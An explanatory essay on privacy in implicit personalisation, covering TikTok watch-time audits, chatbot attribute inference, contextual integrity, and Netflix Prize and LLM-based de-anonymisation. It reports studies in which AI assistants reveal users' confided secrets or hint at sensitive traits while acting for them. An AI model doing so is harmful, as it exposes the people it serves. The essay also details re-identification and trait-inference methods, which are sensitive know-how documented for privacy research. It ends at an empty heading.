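# Privacy risks of implicit personalisation in AI assistants and recommender systems, and who holds the data

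## How products learn about people from what they do

Implicit personalisation adapts a product to a person by observing what they do, without asking what they want. Video feeds, shopping sites, voice assistants and chatbots all do it to some degree. The company behind the product records a person's behaviour and draws conclusions from it about their tastes and circumstances. These conclusions are called inferred attributes, and they are facts or guesses that the person never stated. The company stores the recorded signals and inferred attributes linked to one account or device as a profile. The company that stores the profile and decides how to use it is the data holder.

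Recommender systems, which choose the films, products or posts to show someone, were already using purchase and viewing records in the 2000s. Products now record many more kinds of behaviour, and the software that interprets these records is far more capable. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can infer things about someone's health or job from a single request for help with an email.

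### Explicit and implicit signals

An explicit signal is something a user does to state a preference, such as giving a star rating or a thumbs-down, or tapping "Not interested". An implicit signal is behaviour that a product records during ordinary use and that its designers treat as a preference, such as the time someone spends on a page. Explicit signals are clearer but take effort, and *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (Li, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which only a small percentage of users gave them.

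A video feed can use both implicit and explicit signals. TikTok lists the videos a person watched, finished, liked or skipped among the inputs to its feed, and it offers a "Not interested" option and keyword filters for people who want to state a preference directly. Likes are harder to classify. Li and colleagues call them implicit because the platform infers the preference indirectly, but people mostly press the button to express approval, which is a good reason to call them explicit.

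Few people rate a smart speaker's answers, so its makers look at how the exchange goes. *How we taught Alexa to correct her own defects*, published by Amazon Science in early 2020, describes one such system. If a customer interrupted Alexa and rephrased the request, the system counted the first attempt as a failure. If a song then played for a substantial time, it counted a success. The engineers used millions of such exchanges over three months to compute which wording most often led to success, and had Alexa substitute it. For example, Alexa replaced "play Sirius XM Chill" with "play Sirius Channel 53". The method could go wrong when customers who failed to get the song they wanted asked for the same chart hit instead, which looked like a correction. Amazon counted twelve valid substitutions for every invalid one.

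With a chatbot the signal lies in the wording of the next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled the user's messages in 109 real conversations, looking for praise, rephrased requests, complaints of error and requests for missing information. In longer conversations more than half of the later messages contained feedback of this sort, nearly all of it negative. Someone who asks a chatbot to label the axis of a chart is hardly aware of having rated the chart. Companies do use such evidence: according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the company trained the component that assigned each ChatGPT question to a faster or slower model partly on when users switched models by hand. (OpenAI later withdrew that component for free users and those on its $5 plan, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning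 old habits*.)

"Implicit" describes how the company obtains the information, and users are sometimes aware of it. Li and colleagues interviewed 34 users of feeds such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and found that some skipped videos quickly or clicked on posts deliberately to steer what came next. The researchers call this intentional implicit feedback. Users have to guess how the platform will interpret these actions, and the platform has no sure way to tell whether someone skipped a video to steer the feed or out of boredom.

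### From an action to a recommendation and back

The process is much the same in most products. The company logs an action, converts it into a measure of preference, and merges it with earlier measures into a profile. It then uses the profile to choose content, answers or advertisements, and logs the reaction, which starts the process again.

The middle links are easiest to follow in the classic method for television. In 2008 Hu, Koren and Volinsky, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, started from a quantity r, the amount of a programme that a viewer watched: 0.7 for 70% of it, 2 for two full viewings. They argued that r is a poor measure of liking. A viewer may love a film and see it once, yet watch a merely pleasant series every week; a television may be on while its owner sleeps. So they split r into two numbers. The preference p is 1 if the viewer watched any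 of the programme and 0 otherwise. The confidence c measures how far to trust that preference:

c = 1 + α × r

The constant α sets how fast confidence grows with viewing, and the researchers found that 40 worked well. With α = 40, the formula gives the following.

| Viewing | r | Preference p | Confidence c |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10% of the programme | 0.1 | 1 | 5 |
| 90% of the programme | 0.9 | 1 | 37 |
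| All of it, twice | 2 | 1 | 81 |

Someone who gave up on an hour-long drama after six minutes may well have disliked it. The method still counts those six minutes as interest, just as it does the 90% viewing, and only the confidence differs, at 5 instead of 37. Hu and colleagues knew that implicit data contain little reliable evidence of dislike, and they suggested that a designer could require a minimum amount of viewing before setting p to 1. In their own television tests they replaced r with a logarithm of it, because recorders left running produced values in the hundreds. That narrows the gap further, giving the 10% viewing about 88% as much confidence as the 90% viewing. TikTok's feed instead predicts skips as separate events, and how strongly watch time then affects the feed has to be measured.

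The next link is the profile. Hu and colleagues represent each viewer by a list of numbers x, typically 20 to 200 of them, and each programme by a list y of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the predicted preference. The computer searches for the lists that make this total as small as possible:

Σ c (p − x·y)² + λ (Σ‖x‖² + Σ‖y‖²)

The first sum runs over every pairing of viewer and programme, watched or not. An error about the 90% programme counts 37 times as much as an equal error about one the viewer never opened, so the lists fit preferences with more evidence more closely. The λ term keeps the numbers small to stop the model from fitting chance patterns in the data. The entries in a viewer's list have no labels such as "likes cookery", but the list still predicts behaviour. The researchers trained the model on four weeks of channel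 changes from about 300,000 set-top boxes and tested it on the following week, leaving out programmes that a household had already seen. On a scale where 0% is the top of the recommendation list and a random ordering scores 50%, the programmes people went on to watch ranked at 8.35% on average, compared with 16.46% for a list ordered by popularity alone. More viewing history did not help much beyond a minimum. Each profile covered a set-top box rather than a person, and the researchers suspected the reason was that several people shared the heavily used sets.

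A chatbot's profile of a user can consist of plain sentences. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, divide the work into extracting attributes from past conversations ("user is a Java developer"), selecting those relevant to a new question, and writing an answer that uses them. Chatbot memory works similarly, carrying such statements from one conversation to the next. Extraction is error-prone. Among 1,225 attributes that annotators had marked as uncertain, just over half overgeneralised from thin evidence, as when a model concluded from one translation request that the user "is learning French". Another 16% treated details of the task as facts about the user, as when a model concluded from a fictional cover letter that the user had five years of marketing experience.

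Advertisers often want categories they can name. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the example of "Rural everlasting", a label that data brokers (firms that trade in personal records) gave to older, less educated rural people with low net worth. No such group existed until someone clustered the data and found the grouping useful for marketing.

TikTok estimates how likely a user is to like, share, finish or skip each candidate video, combines the estimates into one score and ranks the videos by it. It then replaces some videos that are too similar to those next to them in the ranking. TikTok logs what the user does next. Because users can only react to the videos they are shown, the log reflects the system's earlier choices as well as the person's tastes. Many of the people Li and colleagues interviewed deliberately skipped or clicked on videos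 to bring back some variety.

### Four kinds of exposure

The chain can expose a person at several points, and the remedies differ, so it helps to keep the kinds of exposure apart.

Products can collect data without the user noticing. According to an article from the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, TikTok tracks watch time to the millisecond, while users themselves do not know how long they spend on the videos they like. Companies usually get permission through a privacy policy, which Nissenbaum considers a hopeless way to give people control over their data.

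Inference exposes things the user never stated. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, imagine a woman who asks ChatGPT to draft a short email requesting sick leave. A model can plausibly infer something about her position at work, her relations with her manager and her health, though she has described none of them. In the best-known case, which predates chatbots, the retailer Target used purchase records to identify pregnant customers. Deleting what you typed does not necessarily delete what a company has inferred from it, and people can hardly contest an inference they have never seen.

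Reuse means taking information that a user gave for one purpose and using it for another. Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users inferences drawn from their own chat histories and asked how comfortable they were with different uses. Average comfort on a five-point scale was 3.75 for the platform improving its conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside applications that act on the user's behalf. The sample is small, and people willing to upload their chat history to a research tool are probably more relaxed than most, so the differences between uses are more informative than the averages themselves. Reuse need not involve sensitive information. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) gives the example of a postal address, which is appropriate to share for a delivery but not in a product-support request.

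Disclosure occurs when information reaches someone else, such as a thief who breaks into the company's servers, a court that orders the company to produce its records, or a relative who sees the recommendations on a shared tablet. Assistants that write on a user's behalf can also disclose information. *PrivacyBench* (Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) simulated a community whose members had secrets, gave assistants access to their emails, chats and purchases, and had another model probe for the secrets in conversation. Without special instructions, the assistants revealed a secret in 15.80% of conversations; an instruction to respect privacy cut the rate to 5.12%. These figures count only complete revelations. In the paper's illustration, an assistant drafting an email to a manager about "future goals" mentions the new job that the user had confided only to a colleague. *InferPriv*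 (2026) covers a subtler leak, in which an assistant's reply accommodates a sensitive trait without mentioning it, so that the recipient can guess the trait. For example, an assistant booking a restaurant might ask for a step-free entrance when the user had specified only a time and a price.

### Contextual integrity

Much of this information was never secret, so it is hard to say what goes wrong when it is shared. Helen Nissenbaum, a scholar of information ethics at Cornell Tech, addresses this with her theory of contextual integrity, which she developed in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) to explain why surveillance in public places can violate privacy. The theory holds that information should be shared according to the norms of the setting in which someone gave it. In an example from Zimmer (2005), *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, patients tell doctors about their physical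 condition but not their salaries, and expect the doctor to keep quiet. Sharing information does not harm privacy if it follows those norms.

Nissenbaum judges a flow of information by five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the condition under which it passes, such as confidentiality or consent. A question about insomnia typed into a chatbot and the same question in an advertiser's database have the same content but different recipients and conditions. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) describes how chatbot memory extends the problem over time, because a detail given for one task can reappear in another.

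Nissenbaum's treatment of inference is the most contested part. Companies commonly assume that if they lawfully hold purchase records, they may also hold whatever they infer from them. She argues that information about a pregnancy inferred from purchases should fall under the norms for pregnancy, whatever rules govern data on vitamins and toiletries, and that tighter rules for the shopping data may even be justified because it can reveal a pregnancy. One objection is that almost any record reveals something, so the restrictions could spread without limit. She replies that societies have tightened such rules before, as the United States did for Social Security numbers.

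Nissenbaum also concedes gaps in her theory. Raw clicks and coordinates have no evident meaning, so no norm applies to them until someone draws an inference from them. The theory's five parameters also don't cover how information is used. If a company collects conversations to answer questions and later mines them to sell advertising, the sender, the recipient and the words stay the same. By 2019 Nissenbaum was increasingly persuaded that the theory needed a sixth parameter to cover use.

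### On the device or in the cloud

On-device processing runs on the user's own phone, computer or speaker. In cloud processing, the device sends the data to be processed on servers that a company operates. Many products use both. For example, a smart speaker typically listens for its wake word on the device and sends the request that follows to the cloud.

When data about a person's behaviour is processed on a server, the company running the server receives a copy. It becomes the data holder because it can decide how long to keep the data, what to combine it with and whom to share it with. Thieves can steal the copy from the company, and courts can order the company to hand it over. When the raw signals and the profile both stay on the phone, the user is in effect the holder. The main dangers are then a lost phone, a relative who knows the passcode, or an app that processes the data on the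 phone but uploads the results.

Recommendation does not strictly require a central store of everyone's behaviour. In the method of Hu and colleagues, calculating one viewer's list of numbers takes only that viewer's own record and the table of programme lists, so a set-top box could in principle download the table and build the profile at home. Updating the table, however, requires data from all the viewers. The largest language models are also too big for a phone, so the most capable chatbots run in the cloud, and users' words are sent there. Convenience also encourages central storage. Nissenbaum observed in 2019 that small businesses, even farms, had moved their records to web and cloud services, and that lax regulation had allowed relatively few owners to accumulate such data.

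## TikTok's feed: learning interests from watch time

TikTok opens on its For You feed, an endless run of short videos that its recommender system picks for each account. New users do not have to follow anyone or name an interest. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, quote TikTok's advice that the best way to shape the feed is to "simply use and enjoy the app", and then measure how much control users have over it. TikTok does not publish how the system works, so the researchers ran test accounts with scripted behaviour and compared them with one another.

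### Copying an account's history

Kaplan and colleagues ran the Android app on simulated phones, because most people use TikTok on a phone and earlier audits had mainly studied the website. A program did the swiping and tapping. The researchers used new accounts, skipped TikTok's question about interests and denied access to contacts. They intercepted the traffic between the app and TikTok's servers to identify which video was playing. They then gave the video's description, hashtags and uploader profile to ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, which classified whether the video belonged to the experiment's topic. Its classifications matched the majority judgement of four human raters in 94% to 96% of cases. It missed about a fifth of the cooking videos, so the cooking figures below are probably a little low.

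Chance plays a large part in TikTok's feed, so two test accounts that behave alike soon see different videos and end up with different histories. If their feeds later diverge, the cause could lie anywhere in those histories. Kaplan and colleagues avoided this problem by copying accounts. They recorded the messages in which the app reports an account's viewing to TikTok, rewrote them so that they appeared to come from a new account, and sent them in. This gave the new account the old one's viewing history without playing any videos on it.

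To check the method, the researchers had one account browse the default feed without searching and watch only the cooking videos. They copied its history to four new accounts, then requested the next 200 videos for each account through a hidden function of the app that returns videos without registering a reaction. The copies received cooking videos at the same rate as the original, within statistical error, and far more often than three fresh accounts did.

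This small test is the clearest evidence in the paper about watch time. The original account had not searched for, liked or followed anything. A record of which videos it had watched or skipped was enough to change what TikTok sent to four other accounts. The test covers only one topic, though, and a common one.

### Three phases of 200 videos

The main experiment used three topics: cooking, which is harmless for most people; fitness, which earlier research had linked to poor body image; and sports betting, which earlier research had linked to gambling addiction. The researchers ran each topic five times, and each run had three phases of 200 videos.

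In Phase 1, an account signalled interest in a topic by searching for it and watching the first 25 results. It then scrolled through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest within two seconds. Of the 200 videos, 89 (44.5%) were on topic for cooking, 89 for sports betting and 76 for fitness. A baseline account that skipped everything received 17 cooking videos. The 44.5% cannot be attributed to watch time alone, because the account had also searched for the topic, which is about as explicit a signal as a user can give.

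Phase 2 tested ways to remove the interest from the feed. The researchers copied the Phase 1 account's feed history, but not its search or the 25 results, to new accounts. Some of these skipped every video, while others watched the on-topic videos and then marked each one "Not interested". A preliminary test with cooking alone also included copies that kept watching. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for the copies that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped and 4.75% for those that pressed "Not interested", which was not statistically different from the baseline. The 30.5% is well below the 44.5% in Phase 1, perhaps because the search had raised the earlier figure, though chance may also have contributed.

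The accounts that pressed "Not interested" had watched the cooking videos first, so the button outweighed the implicit signal from watching them. However, Kaplan and colleagues suspect that many users do not know of the button, which sits in the "Share" menu or appears when the user presses and holds on a video. Pressing "Not interested" cut the topic significantly more than skipping did in ten of the fifteen runs, and skipping worked about as well in the other five.

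In Phase 3, one account in each pair kept rejecting the topic while the other started watching it again. The researchers counted a relapse when the account that had resumed watching received significantly more on-topic videos than the other.

| Topic | On topic in Phase 1 | On topic in baseline | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 89 of 200 | 17 of 200 | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
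| Fitness | 76 of 200 | 3 of 200 | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 89 of 200 | 3 of 200 | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

The "relapse" occurred only after accounts started watching the topic again, as should happen in a feed that learns from watching. It would be more worrying if TikTok kept the old interest on file and revived it faster than it would learn a new one. The experiment cannot show whether this happens, because it has no account that starts watching the topic for the first time in Phase 3. Part of the advantage of "Not interested" may also arise because an account that sees hardly any betting videos has few chances to start watching them again.

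Copying does support a strong but narrower conclusion. When two accounts with the same recorded history behave differently and their feeds diverge, the behaviour is very probably the cause. The size of the effect could be different for a person, because the test accounts had only one interest, never liked or shared anything, and rejected videos more persistently than most people would. They also did not replace the old interest with a new one, which might have pushed the unwanted videos out sooner. Kaplan and colleagues accept that real users who find the button useless may be right about their own feeds.

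### How long a view has to be

The accounts in this audit either watched a video or skipped it almost immediately, so the results do not show how much each additional second counts. Audits have produced conflicting results on whether longer viewing steadily strengthens an interest on TikTok, as it does in Hu and colleagues' television method.

In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat two earlier studies, one of them more than three years old. Those studies had found that following a creator had the strongest effect on the feed, and that watching more than 75% of a video added little. Mosnar and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with watching the strongest signal. Viewing less than the whole video had little effect, playing it twice had slightly more, and playing it four times had a strong effect. They measured this by the share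 of recommended videos whose hashtags matched the interests they had assigned to an account, such as food, pets or gaming.

TikTok may have changed its system between the two studies, but the researchers also found faults in the earlier work. For example, some accounts watched the videos they were supposed to like for a smaller share of their length than other videos. The researchers' own comparison has a weakness too. When they requested the accounts' data from TikTok under EU data protection law, the watch history was almost complete, but most of the likes and follows were missing. The audit used TikTok's website, and likes and follows made there may never have reached the recommender, which would make watching look more influential by comparison.

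The results also depend on how similarity is measured. When Mosnar and colleagues compared accounts in different countries by the proportion of hashtags their videos shared, location made a very large difference. When they counted two videos as similar if they shared at least one hashtag, much of the difference disappeared. The most reliable finding across these audits is that TikTok can learn from watch time alone. The effect of watching for a given number of seconds is much less certain, and a figure from one year may not hold in the next.

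Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Counting How the Seconds Count*, collected the TikTok histories of 100 volunteers. Each history lists the videos a person saw and when each one started, so the gap between start times shows how long the person watched each video. The researchers used a model that processes both pictures and sound to sort 2.65 million videos into 100 groups of similar content. On a typical day, half of a person's viewing time went to five groups, although the feed offered videos from about 52. About four of those five groups changed from one day to the next, and over six months a person's top five groups took up only about a fifth of their viewing time.

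Masood and colleagues tested whether likes and shares change later recommendations, but not whether watch time does. Their data included more than 83,000 likes. Videos shown after a like were, on average, slightly less similar in content to the liked video than those shown before it. People seem to like a video after seeing several of the same kind. The researchers compared at most 100 videos on either side of a like, less than a third of an average day's viewing, so they could have missed a slower effect. In the audit by Mosnar and colleagues, likes began to have a marked effect only after about 1,000 videos.

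### Hard to withhold and hard to retract

A person who wants to keep an interest private can avoid liking videos or following accounts. Lingering is much harder to avoid, because the videos play one after another and the feed measures the time until each swipe. Even skipping a video adds to the record, so the user would have to stop using the feed to withhold the signal altogether.

Retracting an inferred interest is also difficult. Pressing "Not interested" adds a new signal to the old ones, and the audits don't show whether it removes any. Kaplan and colleagues did not test the keyword filters or TikTok's option to refresh the feed. These controls are designed to change what the user sees next. They may leave the viewing history in place, even though a user might reasonably take a cleaner feed to mean that TikTok no longer stores the interest.

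Some interests are more sensitive than cooking. Someone who lingers on betting videos may have a gambling problem that they have told nobody about, and someone who lingers on fitness videos about extreme dieting may have an eating disorder. They may also be curious, appalled or recovering. The recorded watch time looks the same in each case, and the profile can be damaging whether the inference is right or wrong. EU law gives extra protection to data about health and political opinions, but its list of special categories does not include an interest in betting. That inference can still be intimate, just as film ratings can reveal private traits.

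A TikTok feed can itself reveal a user's interests, including their politics. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 test accounts for up to 16 days. Videos matching an account's interests could soon make up about 70% of its feed. Accounts with a preference for one side in US politics received mostly that side's videos, so anyone who saw the feed could have guessed the owner's sympathies. These accounts watched, liked and bookmarked each matching video, so the results do not isolate the effect of watch time.

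### What the feed does not reveal

All these audits infer what TikTok has learned from what it recommends, which can be a poor guide. Pecher and colleagues had eight accounts search for videos about climate change and watch 25 of them each in full. Over the next 15 days, the eight accounts together received six climate videos. Cooking videos, which the accounts also watched whenever they appeared, came to dominate instead. Accounts interested in US politics, treated in the same way, received 5,117 political videos. Someone who saw only the feed would conclude that TikTok had missed the interest in climate change, although its servers had presumably received a record of all 25 views from each account.

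Outsiders cannot see TikTok's internal profile of a user. Test accounts cannot show whether TikTok stores a label such as "gambling" or only a list of numbers that happens to predict interest in betting videos, how long it keeps this data, or whether it uses it for anything besides the feed. Requests for personal data help a little. The histories that Mosnar and colleagues and Masood and colleagues obtained list events, such as a video and the time of viewing. A user can learn a good deal from these histories, but they do not include the system's estimate of how likely the user is to finish the next video.

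Outsiders can try to approximate that estimate. Using the content of the videos and the time of viewing, Masood and colleagues correctly predicted whether a person would watch more than a tenth of a video in about 70% of cases, compared with about half by guessing. TikTok has far more data and can test its predictions on every swipe. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to undergo independent audits and give the auditors access to relevant data, so auditors could in principle examine the profiles themselves.

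### A feed without profiling

The same law lets users stop the profile from being used for recommendations. Article 38 requires very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. The law uses the definition of profiling in the EU's data protection regulation, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person, for example by predicting their interests or behaviour. Ranking videos by watch history qualifies. TikTok is a very large platform, and in 2023 it announced that European users could turn personalisation off, after which For You would show videos popular in their area and around the world.

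Article 38 covers how a platform ranks videos but not what it may record. When a user turns personalisation off, data protection law determines whether TikTok may still log how long they watch each video. The article also does not specify how long the user's choice must last.

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, took Meta to court over that last point in 2025. Facebook and Instagram had feeds without profiling, but users had to look for them, and the apps returned to the profiled feed when someone closed and reopened them. On 2 October 2025, four weeks before a Dutch general election, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta in fast-track proceedings to make the choice of feed last for users in the Netherlands. The court considered that resetting the choice undermines the freedom the law is meant to give users. Meta had two weeks to comply or pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.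 It said it would appeal.

The order binds only Meta, but its reasoning would apply to any platform whose setting resets itself. On a feed that learns from watch time, a reset could quickly undo the user's choice. In the audit by Kaplan and colleagues, 200 videos were often enough to bring back an abandoned topic.

### Who holds the American data

In the United States, the dispute over TikTok has centred on who holds the data. TikTok's creator, ByteDance, is based in Beijing, and US officials feared that Chinese law could compel it to hand over Americans' data. A 2024 law therefore barred TikTok unless ByteDance gave up control. The law also ruled out any continuing "operational relationship" between the American app and ByteDance, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm or an agreement to share data.

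The sale closed in January 2026. A new company, the TikTok USDS (U.S. Data Security) Joint Venture, now operates the American app, according to *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), a legal opinion from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The software company Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and Abu Dhabi-based MGX together own 45% and manage the venture. ByteDance keeps 19.9%. An internal TikTok memo reported by Fortune (2025) assigned another 30.1% to affiliates of existing ByteDance investors.

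According to the same memo, Oracle runs the system that stores US user data within the country. A House Republican Policy Committee memo on the president's order approving the sale describes the same arrangement. The joint venture therefore holds American users' data, and Oracle, one of its owners, stores it. Little of the technical plan is new. According to Fortune (2026), ByteDance had offered domestic storage with Oracle as a partner in 2023, under the name Project Texas, and the main difference now is ownership.

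The extent of TikTok's separation from ByteDance is disputed. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded that federal employees may use TikTok on their work phones because ByteDance no longer controls the app. It relied on a letter from the joint venture's own general counsel for the facts. The opinion is therefore good evidence of the legal structure but weaker evidence of where data flows in practice.

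In the lawsuit behind the *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), investors in TikTok's competitors and an anonymous former TikTok employee allege that ByteDance still has deep operational ties to the American company and can take data from its users. They have an interest in the outcome, and the government told the court that it would ask for the case to be dismissed. Reuters had earlier reported that ByteDance would keep TikTok's US business operations while giving up control of data, content and the algorithm, according to a later Reuters story carried by Hiru News. If ByteDance did keep those operations, it matters a good deal what user information they require.

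The new owners still learn from watch time. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), the internal memo assigned the venture to retrain the recommendation algorithm on US user data, and by March 2026 its general counsel said that work was under way. Mosnar and colleagues ran their accounts in early 2025, and Masood and colleagues finished collecting data before the sale, so their measurements describe the system American users had under ByteDance.

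## Netflix ratings: how recommendation records reveal identity and private traits

In 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to a team that could improve its recommendation system by at least 10%. For this contest, the Netflix Prize, it published 100,480,507 ratings that 480,189 subscribers had given between December 1999 and December 2005. Each entry gave a film, a score from one to five stars and a date. Netflix had replaced the subscribers' names with numbers and left out their addresses.

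Star ratings are explicit signals, but these ones also gave away things that the subscribers had not stated, starting with who they were.

Netflix had assured contestants that even people who knew all their own ratings probably could not reliably identify their own records in the data, because it had released only a sample and had altered some of the entries. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, tested this by obtaining the real rating histories of two acquaintances, and found both people in the release. Netflix had altered at most 1 of 306 ratings in one record and 5 of 229 in the other.

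### Finding one person among 480,189

The attack works because rating records are sparse. Each subscriber has rated a tiny fraction of the catalogue, so two people rarely have similar lists. For most subscribers, no other record in the dataset overlapped with theirs by more than half, even when the researchers compared only which films each person had rated, without the scores or dates.

Sparseness also defeats an older form of protection called k-anonymity, in which a publisher blurs identifying details such as postcode and birth date until at least k people share each combination. The publisher must decide in advance which details identify people, but in a list of films, any title could be one that a colleague knows the person watched.

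The attacker starts with a few films the target has seen, along with approximate ratings and dates. A program compares this information with every record in the release. It gives a record points for each known film, and more points the closer the record's rating and date are to what the attacker believes. Rarely rated films count for more, because each film's weight is 1 divided by the logarithm of the number of subscribers who rated it. A film that 100 people rated counts 2.5 times as much as one that 100,000 people rated. The program declares a match only if the best record's score exceeds the runner-up's by more than 1.5 times the standard deviation of all the scores.

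That last step matters because Netflix had released records for only about one in eight subscribers, so the best-scoring record might belong to a stranger. To test the step, the researchers deleted the target's record and ran the program again. It usually reported, correctly, that the person was missing.

| What the attacker knows | Subscribers singled out |
|---|---|
| 8 films with dates to within 14 days; 2 of the films may be entirely wrong | 99% |
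| 2 films with dates to within 3 days | 68% |
| 8 films outside the 500 most rated, no dates; 2 may be wrong | 84% |

For the 32% of subscribers whom two films did not single out, the attacker was still left with the equivalent of only about eight equally likely candidates. Narayanan and Shmatikov suggest that an attacker could learn enough from a chat with a colleague about films, and 90% of subscribers had rated at least five films outside the top 500.

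These percentages come from simulations, in which the researchers took the attacker's knowledge from the Netflix records themselves and added errors. They also tried the attack with real outside information, the public ratings of a few dozen people on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where many users post under their own names. Two of these people matched a Netflix record. Their best-matching records scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the second-best, whereas the gap for nearly all the other users was no more than 2. The researchers could not confirm the two matches, but chance is a very unlikely explanation for gaps that large. They kept the sample small to respect IMDb's terms of service, so it does not show what share of IMDb users an attacker could identify.

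One of the two people had shared some opinions on IMDb and, without knowing it, many more through Netflix. The Netflix record included strong opinions about *Fahrenheit 9/11* and a documentary on Noam Chomsky, ratings of *Jesus of Nazareth* and *The Gospel of John*, and one star each for two works with gay themes. The researchers inferred the person's politics and guessed at their religion, but did not ask the person whether they were right. Someone can admire a documentary and reject its argument, but a relative or employer who saw the ratings might overlook that.

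The damage is also hard to undo, because once a record is linked to a name, it can be used to identify the same person if they open a new account under a pseudonym and discuss the same films there.

### The cancelled sequel

Netflix awarded the prize in September 2009. By then it had announced a second contest, with a new dataset that was to include demographic information about subscribers. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, contacted the company in October 2009 and in November set out their concerns about re-identification and about what Netflix had promised its customers, according to a letter from an FTC official to Netflix's lawyers (Mithal, 2010).

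Subscribers had meanwhile sued Netflix, alleging that it had broken a federal law that bars video rental firms from disclosing what their customers watch, according to AP's *Privacy issues nix Netflix movie-picking contest* (2010). One plaintiff was a lesbian mother who had not come out, according to IAPP (2010), the association of privacy professionals. Netflix settled the case and cancelled the sequel on 12 March 2010. It told the FTC that it would release any future dataset only to researchers who accepted contractual limits on how they used it. The FTC closed its inquiry without deciding whether Netflix had broken the law.

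In a 2010 open letter to Netflix, Narayanan and Shmatikov called the end of the contest a sad day. They wrote that they had published the first draft of their de-anonymization paper two weeks after the original data release and had expected Netflix to learn from it, for instance by including only customers who opted in.

The 2008 attack needed a table of films, scores and dates, but language models can now work from ordinary writing. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) used the Netflix method as a baseline. The researchers took 9,781 people who discussed films on the forum site Reddit and split each person's posts into two artificial accounts, one for the main film forum and one for five specialist forums. A language model turned the posts into film titles, estimated scores and dates, and the researchers then tried to match the two halves,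 which had only 2.5 films in common on average.

At a threshold strict enough for 99% of guesses to be right, the Netflix method matched the two halves for almost nobody, and a method based on language models matched them for 2.8% of people. That share rose steeply with the number of films the halves had in common. Among people whose halves shared ten or more, the language models matched 48.1%, at a looser threshold where 90% of guesses were right. Professional details identify people more readily than films do. When Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to accounts on the technology forum Hacker News, their method found 45.1% of the people among about 89,000 candidates at the 99% threshold, compared with 0.1% for an adapted version of the Netflix attack. All of these people had publicly linked their two accounts before the researchers removed the links, so they are probably easier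 to find than someone who is trying to hide.

### From identity to traits

A company that runs a recommender usually knows who its customers are, and it can learn other things about them from their ratings. Bhagat, Weinsberg and colleagues (2013) showed in *Recommending with an Agenda* how a recommender could infer the gender, age group or politics of a user who had declined to give them.

Their method extends the one that Hu and colleagues used for television, with x now standing for a user's list of numbers and y for a film's. Bhagat and colleagues added a term for the group that the user belongs to:

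rating = x·y + z + random error

Here z is a number for each film and group that measures how much higher or lower that group, such as women, tends to rate the film after accounting for individual tastes. The recommender learns z from users who have disclosed their gender. When a new user rates some films without disclosing their gender, the recommender calculates how probable those ratings would be from a woman and from a man, then picks the more likely gender.

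The researchers measured success by AUC. For gender, AUC is the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen woman as more likely to be female than a randomly chosen man. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. With complete rating histories, a standard statistical method scored 0.87 for gender and 0.91 for age group (18 to 35 or 36 to 65) on MovieLens, a research dataset of film ratings. It scored 0.78 at distinguishing Democrats from Republicans among 992 Americans who had rated up to 50 television programmes.

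Accuracy figures can be misleading unless the make-up of the group is known. Earlier work by some of the same researchers predicted gender from film ratings with about 80% accuracy. In MovieLens, men outnumber women by 2.5 to 1, so always guessing "male" would be right about 71% of the time. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) infers traits from the films a system recommends to a person. Its best accuracy for gender on MovieLens was 76.4%, a modest gain over always guessing "male". It did better on age, choosing correctly among seven groups in 46.5% of cases.

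### A recommender that picks its questions

Companies often ask new customers to rate a few items because their recommenders have no rating history for these customers. Bhagat and colleagues pointed out that a company could choose the items to expose a private trait, and they devised two ways to do it.

The simpler one ranks all films by the difference between the two groups' z values and presents those with the largest differences first. The other adapts to the user's answers. After each rating, it predicts the ratings the user might give each remaining film and calculates how likely it would then be to misclassify the user. It next presents the film that would reduce this risk the most, and it stops when the risk is low enough.

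After ten questions, the researchers' approach classified people 3% to 20% more accurately than the alternatives, depending on the dataset. After 20, it came reasonably close to methods that used the complete history. The fixed list did about as well as the adaptive one for gender on MovieLens and for politics, where a few titles divided the groups sharply. Users would have had little reason to suspect anything, since their answers produced recommendations nearly as good as if the questions had been asked in random order.

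These results come from a simulation in which the program could "ask" only about items that a person in the dataset had already rated, and the paper is not evidence that any company does this. But a feed like TikTok's doesn't need a questionnaire, because it chooses every video and learns from watch time.

### How weak signals add up

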